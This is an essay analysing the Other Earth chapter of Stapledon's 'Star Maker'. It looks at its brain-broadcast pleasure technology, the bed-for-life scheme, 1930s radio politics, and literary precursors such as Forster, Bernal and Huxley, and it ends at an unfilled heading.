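# Broadcast pleasure on the Other Earth in Olaf Stapledon's "Star Maker"

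## The novel and the world of the Other Men

Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) is a science fiction novel in which a bodiless narrator travels from world to world, looking for minds like his own and eventually for whatever made the universe. The first inhabited planet he finds, in chapter III, is the Other Earth. Its humanlike people, the Other Men, have learned to broadcast recorded pleasures straight into the brain, and some of them plan a society in which everyone spends their whole life in bed receiving these broadcasts. A world war then wrecks their civilization.

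The events of the chapter only partly support the conclusion that the pleasure machine ruined the world. Nobody ever builds the universal scheme, its opponents start the war, and the philosopher who explains his people's history to the narrator dates their decline to centuries earlier. The literary scholar Gerry Canavan (2016) still comes close to that conclusion in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, where he writes that the planet's capacity for higher civilization "more or less shuts down" in the face of radio's easy pleasures. How much the broadcasts contributed to the disaster, and whether a life spent on them would be bad even without a war, depend a good deal on the kind of society Stapledon put them in.

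Stapledon (1886–1950) came from a Liverpool shipping family and spent several childhood years in Port Said. He studied history at Oxford, then worked for a while, without enthusiasm, in the family's Egyptian office. In the First World War he drove ambulances under fire with a Quaker unit. The University of Liverpool gave him a doctorate in philosophy in 1925, and for many years afterwards he taught the subject in its extramural department and for the Workers' Educational Association, which ran classes for working adults. Archives Hub's *The Manuscripts, Correspondence and Books of Olaf Stapledon* describes a man of "broadly socialist ideals" who found that explaining history and philosophy to his students clarified his own ideas. He came to fiction late and made his name in his forties with *Last and First Men* (1930), a history of the next two billion years of humanity. He satirised property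 owners in *Star Maker* but counted himself among them. He did not depend on his teaching for a living, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stapledon, Olaf* quotes his 1934 admission that he lived "chiefly on dividends and other ill-gotten gains".

By the mid-1930s Stapledon was lecturing for disarmament, an end to British imperialism and a socialist world federation. A Spectator reviewer of his *Waking World* remarked in *The New World Order* (1934) that he had stopped speculating about the end of human life in the solar system to consider the end of civilization in the next war. Canavan reports that the Italian invasion of Ethiopia disturbed him so much that it nearly put a stop to *Star Maker*.

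Stapledon expresses the same worry in the preface, dated March 1937. He writes that Europe is in danger of a catastrophe worse than that of 1914. Fascism abroad is growing bolder, Britain itself may be drifting towards militarization and the loss of civil liberties, and an outworn economic system "dooms millions to frustration". He concedes that a book about the stars may look like a distraction, but argues that people involved in a struggle become partisan, however just their cause, and that somebody has to keep looking at human affairs coldly and from a distance. He also warns that by the standards of the novel the book is "remarkably bad" and in fact "no novel at all". The Other Earth chapter fits this description, since it has one named character and very few scenes, and most of it reads like the report of a travelling sociologist with a strong sense of the ridiculous.

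The story starts at night on a hill above an English suburb, where the narrator has gone in some bitterness to ask himself whether his marriage amounts to anything. He calls the marriage an "atom of community". Community is Stapledon's word for the highest social good, in which people see one another clearly, respect what they see, and share a creative task. From the hill the narrator is carried into space without his body, and he visits thousands of stars before he reaches the Other Earth. It resembles his own planet because, he explains, influences he did not yet understand were leading him first to the worlds most like his own.

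The narrator learns about the Other Earth by entering its people's minds. Inside a host he sees and tastes what the host does and follows much of the host's thinking, while keeping his own judgement. Most hosts who notice him take him for a spirit or a symptom of madness, and the more sophisticated apply to the local "Mental Sanitation Officer". The exception is Bvalltu, an ageing philosopher kept from eminence by his unpopular opinions, who invites the narrator to lodge in his mind. The two later leave the planet together, are joined by minds from other worlds, and finally confront the Star Maker as a kind of joint intelligence. Most of these worlds go through what Stapledon called "the familiar crisis", a term Canavan found in a glossary that Stapledon cut before publication. It refers to the struggle to move from an individualistic, uncoordinated order to a consciously planned world community.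 The Other Earth is the first of many worlds that fail to make this change.

### Taste, race and property

The Other Men have birdlike legs, spout-shaped mouths and large, restless nostrils into which their ears also open. They see form better than colour. They hear faint sounds well enough but tell sounds apart badly, so music as humans know it never developed. Instead they have taste, which they experience through their mouths, their moist black hands and their feet. Someone running barefoot across a field is flooded with the flavours of metals, woods, earths and crushed plants. Their language draws on this sense. Their word for a "brilliant" person or idea means "tasty", and their term for "lucid" once described a taste-trail that a hunter could easily follow.

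The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats these senses as a reminder that human values are relative to human equipment. Stapledon also makes them a basis for racism. The Other Men sort one another into races by flavour, and each race takes its own flavour as proof of its finer mental qualities. Canavan reads this as satire on the racism of Stapledon's own day, with the Other Men's prejudice just as irrational and merely "keyed to different sensory input". The novel's details support this reading. Flavour was once a true sign of descent, but migration and the genetic changes that came with industry have long since made it meaningless, to the point that members of one family may disgust each other. The prejudice persists anyway. In the country the narrator knows best, the correct flavour is a particular saltness. In all his years there he meets only one man who has it naturally, a peasant,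 and nearly everyone else fakes it. Nobody has found a way to disguise the taste of copulation, so newly married couples make shattering discoveries about each other's flavour on the wedding night.

One flavour, the bitter-sweet, is too strong to hide. The people who first carried it had a reputation for cunning, and their neighbours massacred them from time to time. The flavour can now appear in a child of any family, and persecution follows unless the parents can afford to buy an "honorary salting" from the state. Stapledon does not name the real-world model, but in a book published in 1937 it is almost certainly European antisemitism.

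The economy is capitalist, and Stapledon describes how it breaks down. A small minority owns nearly all the land, mines, factories, railways and ships, and everybody else works for them or starves. The owners use labour to make more machines instead of feeding the hungry, because only the machines might bring a profit. As machines compete, profits fall, wages fall with them, and people can buy less. Firms destroy goods they cannot sell while the unemployed go without food and clothes.

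Prejudice against the pariahs combines race and class. A new flavour, sour, astringent and impossible to disguise, has appeared in the crowded industrial districts and spread within a couple of generations through the poorest parts of the working class. The well-to-do find it nauseating, and Stapledon explains that it has become an unconscious symbol of all the guilt and fear that the oppressors feel towards the oppressed. The prejudice is also convenient, because when mass unemployment comes, employers dismiss the pariahs first, and respectable opinion then blames unemployment on the pariahs' worthlessness. Politicians debate whether to enslave them, sterilize them, kill them, or work them to an early death. The proposal to work them to death causes public outrage at first, but the country then adopts it without ever saying so.

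In one episode set in the slums, a millionaire who made his money from an opium-like drug gives the city some handsome tenements, with rents high enough to keep pariahs out. When the world economic crisis comes, the tenants cannot pay, and within a year the blocks are almost empty and the evicted tenants are camping in the gardens. The Other Men are merciless towards the unemployed but passionately tender towards the sick. Anyone in the camp who becomes seriously ill gets the best medical care available, so the campers do everything they can to fall ill. They soon fill the hospitals, and the authorities hurriedly turn the empty tenements into wards, where some of the evicted return as patients. The episode resembles the later plan to keep the whole population in bed, fed and tended by staff, though Stapledon does not connect the two.

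Technology on the Other Earth is uneven. The Other Men travel in steam trains the size of terraced streets and drive their ships with paddle wheels. The thin air has kept them from flying, though they use rockets to carry mail and to bombard one another. They are far ahead of Earth in radio and television. They have no newspapers, so everyone except the pariahs carries a pocket receiver to get the lottery and sporting results. The national stations also transmit compositions of taste and smell, which the receiver plays on the skin of the hand, and men and women keep one hand permanently in a pocket. A separate wavelength soothes infants. When broadcasting to the brain is introduced, people are already used to carrying broadcast pleasures with them.

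### The narrator's confidence in his own kind

The narrator who reports all this keeps assuring the reader that Earth is different. He suspects that some hidden factor dooms the Other Men to a frustration that "my own nobler species need never fear". When war breaks out among them, he reflects that humans in the same position would surely never have let themselves be so completely overwhelmed. He says that humans may be foolish, but they regain their sanity at the last moment.

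Stapledon gives several signs that he does not share this confidence. The narrator keeps noticing likenesses. He ends his account of the economic collapse with "A familiar story!", and when he mentions the world economic crisis he notes in brackets that this phrase is familiar too. Readers who began with the preface have also just seen Stapledon warn of a European catastrophe worse than 1914. By the start of chapter IV, Bvalltu has had the narrator describe Earth at length and has found there much the same mixture of the splendid and the ironical that the narrator found on the Other Earth. He is "far from agreeing" that his own world is the more grotesque.

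The narrator comes nearer to describing the method when he says that mental mechanisms which common sense or moral sense tempers in humans stand out among the Other Men "in flagrant excess". This is a fair definition of caricature, in which Earth's habits appear without their usual restraints. But not everything he says about the difference between the two species is a joke at his expense. He grants that the Other Men are neither less intelligent nor less moral than humans, and his suspicion of a hidden factor has some support, since Bvalltu believes that his people are in a long mental decline. The irony is directed at the narrator's certainty that his own species is safe.

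### Radio in the 1930s

The radio habits that Stapledon exaggerated in the Other Men were quite recent. Regular broadcasting was about fifteen years old in 1937, and countries had settled on different ways of funding and controlling it.

The BBC had a monopoly on broadcasting in Britain. Listeners paid ten shillings a year for a licence, the BBC carried no advertisements, and a royal charter kept it at some distance from the government. Its Director-General was Sir John Reith (BBC, 1932), a Presbyterian minister's son who had served as an officer in the war and thought that radio should improve people. In an interview published by Connected Histories of the BBC, Olive Shapley, who joined the BBC in the North of England in 1934, said that staff in the regions were possibly "a little bit removed" from Reith. In the winter of 1931–32 the BBC ran six parallel courses of lectures on the state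 of the world for 24 weeks, with speakers such as T. S. Eliot, Julian Huxley and William Beveridge. That winter the critic Harold Nicolson got into a dispute with the BBC over a talk on James Joyce and his banned novel *Ulysses*. The novelist E. M. Forster defended the BBC against its critics. In *From the archive*, Forster (1931) recalled a time when attacks on it did no harm and old ladies who disagreed with a talk could take off their earphones and shout "rubbish" into them.

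American stations got most of their income from advertising. An American bulletin, Education by Radio (1933), argued against letting one state give up its radio rights to save money. According to the bulletin, citizens could either pay for a public service directly, at a cent and a half per person each year, and control it, or accept private commercial censorship and "what the advertisers choose to give". On the Continent, Radio Normandy and Radio Luxembourg sold airtime to sponsors and broadcast English programmes across the Channel. They were most successful on Sundays, when Reith kept the BBC solemn. In Germany, the propaganda ministry under Joseph Goebbels took control of all broadcasting in 1933, and manufacturers began to make a cheap "people's receiver" so that the ministry's broadcasts could reach every home.

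Stapledon divides the countries of the Other Earth along similar lines. The "respectable" ones, where broadcasting is "under the control of retired soldiers or good churchmen", at first refuse the new brain broadcasts. The "commercial" and "disreputable" ones adopt them at once and air them among advertisements for patent medicines. Broadcasting in the first group looks much like Reith's BBC, where his deputy, Charles Carpendale, was a retired admiral and the chief engineer, Peter Eckersley, had to leave in 1929 over a divorce. The second looks like American radio and the sponsored stations on the Continent. German radio fits neither group well. Its nearest counterpart comes later in the chapter, when stations everywhere start stirring up hatred of foreign peoples.

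These matches are inferred from resemblance. Stapledon names no real broadcaster in the chapter, and Canavan, in discussing it, writes of mass media in general. Around 1930 Stapledon wrote a radio play for the BBC, *Far Future Calling*, which was never produced, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. It is unclear whether he had also given radio talks by 1937, so the retired soldiers and good churchmen may or may not portray people he had worked with.

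## How pleasure was broadcast to the brain, and who controlled it

Stapledon describes the devices in the order the Other Men invent them. The first is a pocket receiver that works on the same principle as ordinary radio. The station converts a composition into a pattern of radio waves, and the set converts the pattern back into tastes and smells. The user tastes the broadcast with the hand, as a human hears a radio broadcast with the ear.

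The sexual receiver bypasses the hand and every other sense organ. The customer puts on a skull-cap that acts directly on the brain centres and gives him the touch, taste, smell and sound of making love to a "delectable and responsive woman". Stapledon does not mention sight. The sensations come from a man known as a love-broadcaster, who is either having the experience in a distant studio or recorded it earlier on steel tape, a medium that the BBC had also begun to use. The customer receives only the man's sensations, not the woman's, although some countries also allow programmes for female listeners. Stapledon calls the method radio-brain-stimulation. He does not explain how the studio picks up a performer's sensations, or how the cap finds the right place in a stranger's brain.

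The invention starts a moral controversy. Some governments allow broadcasts for men only, to protect the innocence of women. Elsewhere the clergy suppress the whole project, calling it a diabolical substitute for the immaculate union, a mainly sexual ecstasy that worshippers reach by contemplating intercourse with God. Much of the priests' power rests on their ability to bring on this ecstasy through ritual and other psychological techniques, so they are protecting their power as well as their doctrine. Militarists fear that men who can have convincing embraces cheaply and without a partner will father fewer children, leaving the armies short of soldiers.

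The respectable countries therefore hold back at first, while the commercial ones begin broadcasting sex. Popular "radio love-stars" and aristocrats short of money broadcast their embraces between advertisements for products such as taste-proof gloves and "degustatants", preparations that hide a person's flavour. Some of the advertisers thus profit from the Other Men's racism, which is based on flavour.

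Engineers soon extend the method to other pleasures, and stations in every country adopt it. The receivers are simple, and everybody but the pariahs can afford one. A factory hand can enjoy a banquet without paying for it or feeling overfull, dance expertly without having learned, and race motor-cars without danger. Someone in the icy north can lie on a tropical beach, and someone in the tropics can take up winter sports. Listeners like the broadcasts because they provide pleasure without the usual expense, practice, risk or travel, and a government that would rather not pay for real improvements has the same reason to like them.

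### Slums, strikes and the studios

Governments discover the political value of the broadcasts only after the invention has spread. People tolerate slums more easily when they have an unfailing supply of imaginary luxury, which costs much less than housing. A government can shelve a reform it dislikes by telling the public that the reform would harm the national radio system. When workers strike or riot, the authorities can often end the trouble by threatening to close the studios or by "flooding the ether at a critical moment with some saccharine novelty".

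Stapledon gives the strikes and riots a single sentence, but an example shows why the threat to close the studios would work. Suppose a factory hand is deciding whether to join a strike. He expects to lose 10 shillings in wages while it lasts, and he thinks it has an even chance of winning him an extra 30 shillings over the next year. That chance is worth 15 shillings, so he expects to gain 5 by striking. Then the government announces that the studios will close until the strikers go back. If he values the programmes he would miss at more than 5 shillings, the strike is no longer worth joining, even though nobody has cut his pay or sent in the police.

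The threat also affects the man's family and neighbours, who would lose their programmes even though they are not on strike. They therefore have every reason to press him to go back to work. Someone with a warm house, good company and a little money to spend would lose only an entertainment, but someone in a slum might lose nearly everything pleasant in the day. A government that leaves the slums as they are therefore makes its threat more effective.

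With the saccharine novelty, the authorities do not have to threaten anyone or forbid anything. If the stations release an especially sweet new programme on the morning of a march, every striker who marches has to miss it, and those who stay at home may not even feel defeated.

This power has limits that Stapledon does not discuss. A government that actually closed its studios for a month would leave millions of people in slums with nothing to distract them, so it has to hope that the threat is enough. The threat would be weaker if listeners could pick up a foreign station, as the British could with Radio Luxembourg. It would not work on the pariahs, who cannot afford receivers, but employers have already dismissed nearly all of them, so few of them have any labour to withdraw.

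### The Communists and the bargain with priests and soldiers

The Communists of the Other Earth condemn the broadcasts as "pure Capitalist dope", designed to prevent the "otherwise inevitable" dictatorship of the proletariat. Stapledon is gently mocking a party that thinks its victory is inevitable but also thinks a radio programme could prevent it. Still, the charge accurately describes how governments use the broadcasts. The great owners privately agree with it, since they favour the programmes, in moderation, as an opiate for discontented workers. The Communists are wrong only about the origin of the broadcasts, which began as a commercial amusement before governments discovered their political use.

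The Left's opposition to the broadcasts makes governments and the propertied classes readier to accept them. It also makes it possible to buy off the priests and soldiers, who are the Communists' natural enemies. The churches get a larger share of broadcasting time for religious services and a tenth of all licence fees. They turn down an offer to broadcast the immaculate union, which does them no harm, because the public comes to believe that the ecstasy is too spiritual to travel by radio and values it more. The more advanced clergy concede that the difficulty might disappear if everyone went over to radio-bliss.

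The soldiers get a state subsidy for maternity, a tax on bachelors, and regular broadcasts of military propaganda. The subsidy and the tax directly address their original complaint, since both are meant to make up for the babies that the skull-cap prevents.

The rest of the bargain concerns the staff of the Broadcasting Authorities, the official bodies that run the stations. Married employees lose their jobs unless they can prove they have never spent a night away from their husbands or wives. The Authorities also agree to weed out anyone they suspect of sympathy with "such disreputable ideals as pacifism and freedom of expression".

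None of these terms concerns how the broadcasts affect the people who receive them. Priests who had called the device diabolical, and soldiers who had thought it worse than contraception, accept it in return for money, airtime and a say in who works at the stations. The purge of the staff may be the most dangerous term, though it seems the pettiest. When the war scare comes, the stations already carry military propaganda routinely and have dismissed the employees most likely to object.

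### The bed-for-life scheme

During the narrator's last years on the planet, somebody invents a system that lets a person stay in bed for the rest of his life, receiving programmes the whole time. The system is already in use. Doctors and nurses attached to the Broadcasting Authority feed the subscriber, see to his bodily functions and massage him from time to time in place of exercise. The service is expensive, so the first people to use it must be the well-to-do, rather than the slum-dwellers whom the ordinary programmes help to keep quiet.

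The rest is only planned. The inventors hope to offer the service to everybody before long, but people in bed need nurses and cooks, so the inventors expect machinery to take over that work in stages. Automatic factories would produce liquid food, pipes would carry it to the subscribers' mouths, and an intricate sewage system would take away the waste. Subscribers could press a button for an electric massage.

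An "automatic endocrine-compensation system" would replace doctors and work rather like a thermostat. When a person's blood chemistry drifted out of balance, the change would cause the apparatus to draw whatever was missing from the communal drug-pipes.

The performers would also become unnecessary, because by then the Authority would have recorded every possible pleasant experience "from the most exquisite living examples" and could transmit the recordings continuously in many alternative programmes. A few technicians and organizers might still have to supervise the system, but if they shared the work properly, each would be busy for only a few hours a week.

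The plan also covers birth and death. Children, "if future generations were required", would develop outside the womb. A World Director of Broadcasting would draw up the mental and physical specifications of the ideal "listening breed", so the Authority would breed listeners to suit its programmes. Special programmes would then prepare the infants for adult life on the radio, and they would move by stages from cots to full-sized beds, never living outside them. Unless medicine had found a way to prevent old age and death, listeners could press another button towards the end of life and die without pain.

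A person in one of these beds could still choose a few things, mainly programmes, massage and a painless death. The Authority would control the food, the drugs, the recordings and the design of the next generation. It would have far more power than a government that could only threaten to close the studios, because people who have spent their lives in bed would starve without the pipes. It would also have less reason to use that power, since people who do no work cannot strike. Stapledon does not say who would appoint the World Director, or what anyone in bed could do about a bad one.

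### Earlier versions of the idea

Several parts of this picture were already in print by 1937. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) had put the human race into separate underground rooms and left a machine to look after them. Vashti, a lecturer, lives in an armchair in a hexagonal cell. She presses buttons for food, music, literature and hot baths, and when she feels unwell an apparatus drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and squirts medicine into her mouth. Her son Kuno mentions the tubes for food, medicine and music that run through the city. The authorities also control birth and death. They kill infants who promise to be too strong, and they refuse Kuno permission to become a father because he is the wrong type. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after an unsuccessful lecture, but is refused because the death rate must not exceed the birth rate.

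The sensations are quite different, however. The Machine works through Vashti's eyes and ears. She sees her friends on a glowing plate, which does not convey nuances of expression, and hears them through a tube. She is also extremely busy, since she knows several thousand people, gives and attends lectures, and is always looking for "ideas", preferably second-hand ones. The Other Men in their beds would have much richer sensations but nobody to talk to.

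Control also works differently in Forster's story. A Central Committee issues announcements but does not really direct events, and nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole. The Committee's one threat is Homelessness, which means being put out into the open air to die. In both stories the authorities control something people cannot do without, but the Committee uses its threat against individuals, while the governments of the Other Earth threaten to close the studios to manage whole populations.

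The physicist J. D. Bernal speculated about connecting nerves to machines in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He pointed out that nerve impulses are electrical, and that surgeons might therefore permanently attach nerves to apparatus that sends messages to them or receives messages from them. He described the limbs of a civilized worker as "mere parasites" that use up nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food, and imagined a future person as a brain in a short cylinder, with artificial organs to supply its blood. Instruments of many kinds would serve as its senses, and it would operate machinery at a distance. Two brains with such connections could be joined by radio as easily as by wire.

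Bernal wanted these changes to extend human powers. His transformed people would see infra-red light, handle materials at great distances, think together and eventually explore the interior of the stars. Dancing, poetry and love-making belong to what he calls the larval stage, the first sixty to a hundred and twenty years, before a person leaves the body behind. The bed-for-life scheme instead keeps the dancing and love-making while giving up the use of the body. A brain in one of Bernal's cylinders would send as well as receive, whereas a person in bed would receive and press a few buttons. Bernal expected the transformed people to take control of the surgery that produced them.

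Stapledon knew Bernal's book, and his preface acknowledges it for certain ideas about artificial planets. He mentions no other debt to it, and the resemblances are not close enough to establish one. The most specific resemblance is the children who develop outside the womb, but that idea was already widely known, and Bernal himself credits the prediction to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane.

"The City of the Living Dead", by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt, comes nearer to the life in bed. The American magazine *Science Wonder Stories* published it in May 1930, according to *Strange Tales and Science Fiction*. In the story, city-dwellers lie with their nerves connected to machines that supply them with imaginary adventures. Direct stimulation, pleasure and permanent withdrawal from the world thus all appeared in print seven years before *Star Maker*. But the story has machines in a city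 rather than a broadcasting service that a government can threaten to switch off. The two versions are probably independent, since The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Stapledon as unaware of genre science fiction, at least at first, and startled when he eventually saw the magazines.

The closest political precedent is Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Its characters talk about going to a "feely", a film with touch and smell added, at the Alhambra as people in 1932 talked about going to the cinema. The audience hold metal knobs on the arms of their seats and feel the actors' kisses on their own lips. The effect reaches them through the body and ends with the show, and they go to work the next morning. One of the ten World Controllers who govern the planet defends the feelies as something society must accept for the sake of stability, having given up high art for agreeable sensations.

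Huxley also describes a scene much like the broken strikes. The state issues its workers with a pleasure drug called soma, and when a rebel throws one group's ration out of a window, they riot. The police calm them by spraying soma vapour into the air and playing a soothing recorded speech. As on the Other Earth, people depend on a supply of pleasure, and the authorities restore order with an extra dose at the right moment. But Huxley's Controllers maintain soma and the feelies deliberately, to keep order, whereas on the Other Earth entertainers and advertisers create the habit to make money, and the governments later take advantage of it.

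## What destroyed the Other Men

Enthusiasm for the plan to put everybody to bed spreads quickly through all the civilized countries. Its supporters become pacifists, arguing that war would never occur if governments adopted radio-bliss, Stapledon's name for a life of broadcast pleasure, and that a world war would delay its adoption indefinitely. They organize a peace movement, which sweeps every country because people want the broadcasts so badly. The movement leads to an International Broadcasting Authority, which is meant to promote radio-bliss, settle quarrels between the empires and eventually take over the sovereignty of the world.

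Economic breakdown has driven the empires into desperate competition for markets, old tribal fears and hatreds make their quarrels worse, and one war scare follows another. Stapledon does not blame the broadcasts for any of this.

Old-fashioned religious people and militant nationalists also oppose the scheme. Both believe that it is man's glory to be active. The religious believe that only self-discipline, mortification of the flesh and constant prayer can prepare a soul for eternal life. The nationalists of each country believe that their own people have a sacred trust to rule the baser kinds, and that only the martial virtues will get anyone into Valhalla. The churches and armies had earlier accepted money and airtime in return for tolerating the broadcasts, but this evidently did not satisfy their more earnest members.

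Many of the great owners, who had liked the programmes in moderation, also change sides. They crave power, and for that they need people whose labour they can command. An hour of listening after a shift keeps workers quieter, but people who go to bed for life stop working altogether. The owners therefore devise the Other Fascism, which Stapledon describes as "at once an opiate and a spur". It is a movement of nationalism and racial hatred, with a mystical cult of race and state, a scorn for reason and a taste for brutal mastery. It appeals to the generous motives of the young as well as to their vilest ones.

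Meanwhile the religious and the sincere militarists decide to save the Other Men in spite of themselves by goading them into war, using all the resources of propaganda and financial corruption. Stapledon considers them "rightly dismayed" by the base motives behind the new internationalism, but equally wrong-headed themselves. The greed for radio-bliss is by now so general that it nearly prevents the war. According to the narrator, the war party would never have succeeded without the great armourers, who supply wealth and long experience of fomenting strife.

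Stapledon was saying something similar in his lectures. Canavan quotes a speech in which he said that "today nearly all men want peace", and that the exceptions were "frustrated vindictive perverts and dupes" and people who made arms for profit. Most of the Other Men also want peace, but for a reason Stapledon found unworthy.

### The war

The war party stirs up trouble between one of the older commercial empires and a recently industrialized state that is already a Great Power and badly needs markets. Stapledon names no real countries, but Britain and Japan would have fitted these descriptions in 1937. Radio, which had been the main force drawing the peoples together, suddenly becomes the main stimulus to nationalism in each country. The stations tell their listeners morning, noon and night that enemies with a foul and subhuman flavour are plotting to destroy them, and support this with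 armament scares, spy stories and accounts of foreign sadism.

A dispute then breaks out over a frontier province. In a large provincial town, Bvalltu and the narrator watch the people give way to "almost maniacal hate", forgetting even their own safety. Panic-stricken governments fire long-range rockets, which destroy several capitals within a few weeks. Starving crowds leave the cities to loot and kill in the countryside, disease spreads, social services collapse, and military dictators take over.

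Stapledon does not explain how stations that had recently encouraged people to feel like citizens of the world could change so quickly, or what the International Broadcasting Authority was doing meanwhile. The earlier bargain with the soldiers, which brought military propaganda and a purge of the staff, probably explains much of this.

The hate campaign also seems not to need very advanced technology. Spy stories and atrocity reports, true or false, are ordinary news, and European newspapers printed a great many of them in 1914. Nobody in the chapter broadcasts hatred directly into the brain centres, so the Other Men might have had much the same war with ordinary radio.

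### Bvalltu's explanation

A few days after the bombardment of the metropolis of Bvalltu's country, Bvalltu and the narrator go back to help with the rescue work, but the centre is still so hot that they cannot get past the first suburb. The narrator remarks that a future age will look back on all this madness with amazement. Bvalltu, sitting among the ruins in his gas mask, replies that his race has probably doomed itself. The narrator protests that, although this is about the fortieth city to be destroyed, the race will surely get through the crisis some day and go forward from strength to strength. Bvalltu then reveals something he has deliberately kept from the narrator.

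He believes the whole species goes through mental cycles of some twenty thousand years, which affect all races in all climates at the same time. At the bottom of a cycle, the Other Men are savages, duller than human beings have ever been. They climb through barbarism to a period in which whole populations become generous, self-disciplined and clear-headed, and do away with serious injustice. A "general loosening of fibre" follows. Thinkers live on the achievements of the past, and people grow less honest with themselves and less sensitive to others. Institutions that depended on decent citizens stop working, and tyrants take advantage. Material comfort lingers for some centuries before savagery returns.

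Educated people generally believe that the race is still progressing and has not yet reached its peak. Bvalltu and a few friends think it peaked many centuries ago. In that period states disarmed at the risk of being destroyed, and gained peace and prosperity. People turned prisons into libraries and colleges, and saw locks and keys only in museums. The four great priesthoods exposed their own mysteries and gave their wealth to the poor. After some five hundred years, people began to use locks and weapons again.

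Bvalltu's evidence for the decline since then is of mixed quality. He argues that all the great founding ideas of modern science are centuries old, and that recent discoveries, however sensational, only recombine them. He thinks scientific method is so productive that people of no great originality can go on getting results from it for centuries. He also points to the spread of nervous diseases. A sceptic could reply that better doctors would also find more nervous disease, and that nearly every new idea can be made to look like a recombination of old ones. But the narrator had independently begun to suspect a decline. The Other Men's institutions seemed to him to require kinder and more reasonable people than the ones now running them, and the Other Men often seemed to be trying to remember something very important that they had forgotten.

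Nobody knows what causes the cycles. One scientist has proposed cosmic rays. Geological evidence confirms that their intensity varies, perhaps because of changes in a nearby cluster of young stars. Many facts suggest that minds decline when the rays are stronger, but it is still doubtful whether the two cycles coincide.

Bvalltu is inclined to blame civilization itself. He considers artificial food, the nervous strain of modern life, interference with natural selection and the softer upbringing of children, but commits to none of them because the evidence suggests that the decline had already begun at the start of the scientific age, or even earlier. He therefore also considers whether something in the golden age started it. Young people raised in a perfected society may inevitably rebel towards laziness, "romantic individualism and sheer devilment", and science and machinery may then have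 made the decline worse.

The two theories differ greatly on the role of science. Those who blame the cosmic rays think science came too late. If the race had discovered it centuries earlier, while its minds were at their best, it would have built a highly mechanized utopia and almost certainly found some protection against the rays. If Bvalltu is right, science may be part of the cause, but it cannot be the whole cause.

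Shortly before the narrator leaves, a geologist finds a fossil diagram of a very complicated radio set, printed some ten million years earlier, or about five hundred cycles of twenty thousand years. The society that made it has left no other trace. The public settles on the comforting view that a less hardy, non-human species must have made it, reasoning that man would never have fallen from such a height. Bvalltu thinks that man has climbed to roughly this height again and again. The diagram gives his view some support, but it is a single object, and although it shows that somebody once had radio, it doesn't show what became of them.

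This decline differs from earlier ones because the planet's gravity is weak and its thin atmosphere is slowly escaping into space. Living things have adapted to the loss so far, but the bodies of the Other Men can adapt no further. Their one hope was to find a remedy before the next age of barbarism, and Bvalltu thinks the chance was always slight. The war has set research back a century, just as the minds needed for it are deteriorating. When the narrator leaves, the Other Men are still alive, but their cities are in ruins and their extinction is almost certain. He is so horrified that he decides the maker of the universe must be Hate. Bvalltu looks for a daytime star through the smoke and insists on praising the Star Maker anyway.

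### How far the broadcasts were to blame

If Bvalltu has the dates right, the pleasure broadcasts cannot have caused the long decline, which started centuries before anyone invented them. The record of earlier cycles leads to the same conclusion. As far as the relics show, the previous civilization never got beyond the crude machinery of Earth's mid-nineteenth century, and the ones before it stopped at still earlier stages. They all collapsed without radio, except possibly the people who drew the diagram.

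There is a stronger case that the appeal of the broadcasts was a symptom of loneliness. The narrator describes the Other Men as passionately sociable and very lonely. They are constantly getting together, he says, but "they never really got there", because each searches his neighbour's eyes for an image of himself. Such people might well prefer recorded company to real company. But Stapledon does not draw the connection himself, and poverty would explain the popularity of free banquets without any theory of mental decline.

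The effect of the broadcasts on the war is harder to judge. The prospect of universal radio-bliss frightened the owners into creating the Other Fascism and provoked the believers into seeking a war, but it also produced the only peace movement strong enough to hold them back. Without the scheme, the empires would still have been fighting over markets, and the war might have come sooner. The national radio networks did more obvious harm than the pleasures they carried, because they let a small war party repeat the same accusations to almost everyone, all day long.

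On other worlds in the novel, bliss or radio does cause the damage. The plant-men of chapter VII live on a small, airless planet. At night they work and quarrel much as humans do. By day they attach themselves to their roots, spread their leaves and fall into an ecstasy in which they feel united with the source of all being. They then learn to inject the products of artificial photosynthesis, which lets them stay awake all day, and they dig up their roots for raw material. They come to suffer from a disease of "purely mechanical living" and fight a great deal of war. Eventually they grow new roots from the few that are left and return to alternating between work and ecstasy, and for a brief period they are wiser than ever.

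The plant-men then go too far the other way, spending more and more of their nights as trees as well, until their active intelligence dies out for good. The natural biological mechanism that keeps the planet's last water and gases from escaping continues to work for a long time without attention. But industry had raised the population beyond what the mechanism could supply, and the strain eventually causes leaks, which nobody repairs. The plant-men pass from ecstasy into sickness and bewilderment, and die.

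Stapledon mentions the Other Earth when he introduces the problem of small planets losing their air, so he had the comparison in mind at least there. The plant-men die because nobody is looking after the air. War destroyed the Other Men's slender hope of avoiding the same end, but they might have met it even if their peace movement had won. Peace would have saved the laboratories, but the bed-for-life scheme keeps only a few technicians at work, for a few hours a week, to supervise the broadcasts. Nothing in the chapter indicates who would have worked on the atmosphere.

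The bird-clouds, also in chapter VII, are flocks of sparrow-sized creatures, and each flock has a single mind. Radio waves passing among the birds hold this mind together as long as the flock stays within about a cubic mile. On one of their worlds, individualists fight a party that wants to unite the whole planet in one mind. The individualists use artillery and poison gas. Their opponents rely mainly on overwhelming radio stimulation, which breaks down the individualists' minds and lets the victors reorganize most of the surviving birds into new, loyal flocks. On the Other Earth, radio also acts directly on the brain, but only to give pleasure. Governments there get their way by threatening to switch the pleasures off, and the stations later stir up the Other Men's war with ordinary lies.

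Oddly, Stapledon presents the conquest as progress. The new world-mind soon passes beyond the narrator's understanding, which in this novel is usually a sign that a race has come through its crisis. Stapledon clearly did not object in general to joining minds by radio, and he was willing to let it happen by rather ruthless means.

Stapledon had no general objection to machinery either. Another world belongs to fish-like and spider-like creatures who live in lifelong pairs. Industry nearly ruins them, because only the spider-like partners can work on dry land with fire and electricity, and the resulting war poisons the ocean. The survivors repair the partnership, then rebuild the power stations and laboratories, this time using industry for a common social purpose. Much later they are exploring other planets, while fifty thousand million of the fish-like partners live at home in "natatory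 delight and intense mental activity". The utopias of chapter IX also keep machinery subordinate to social purposes.

### Two modern readings

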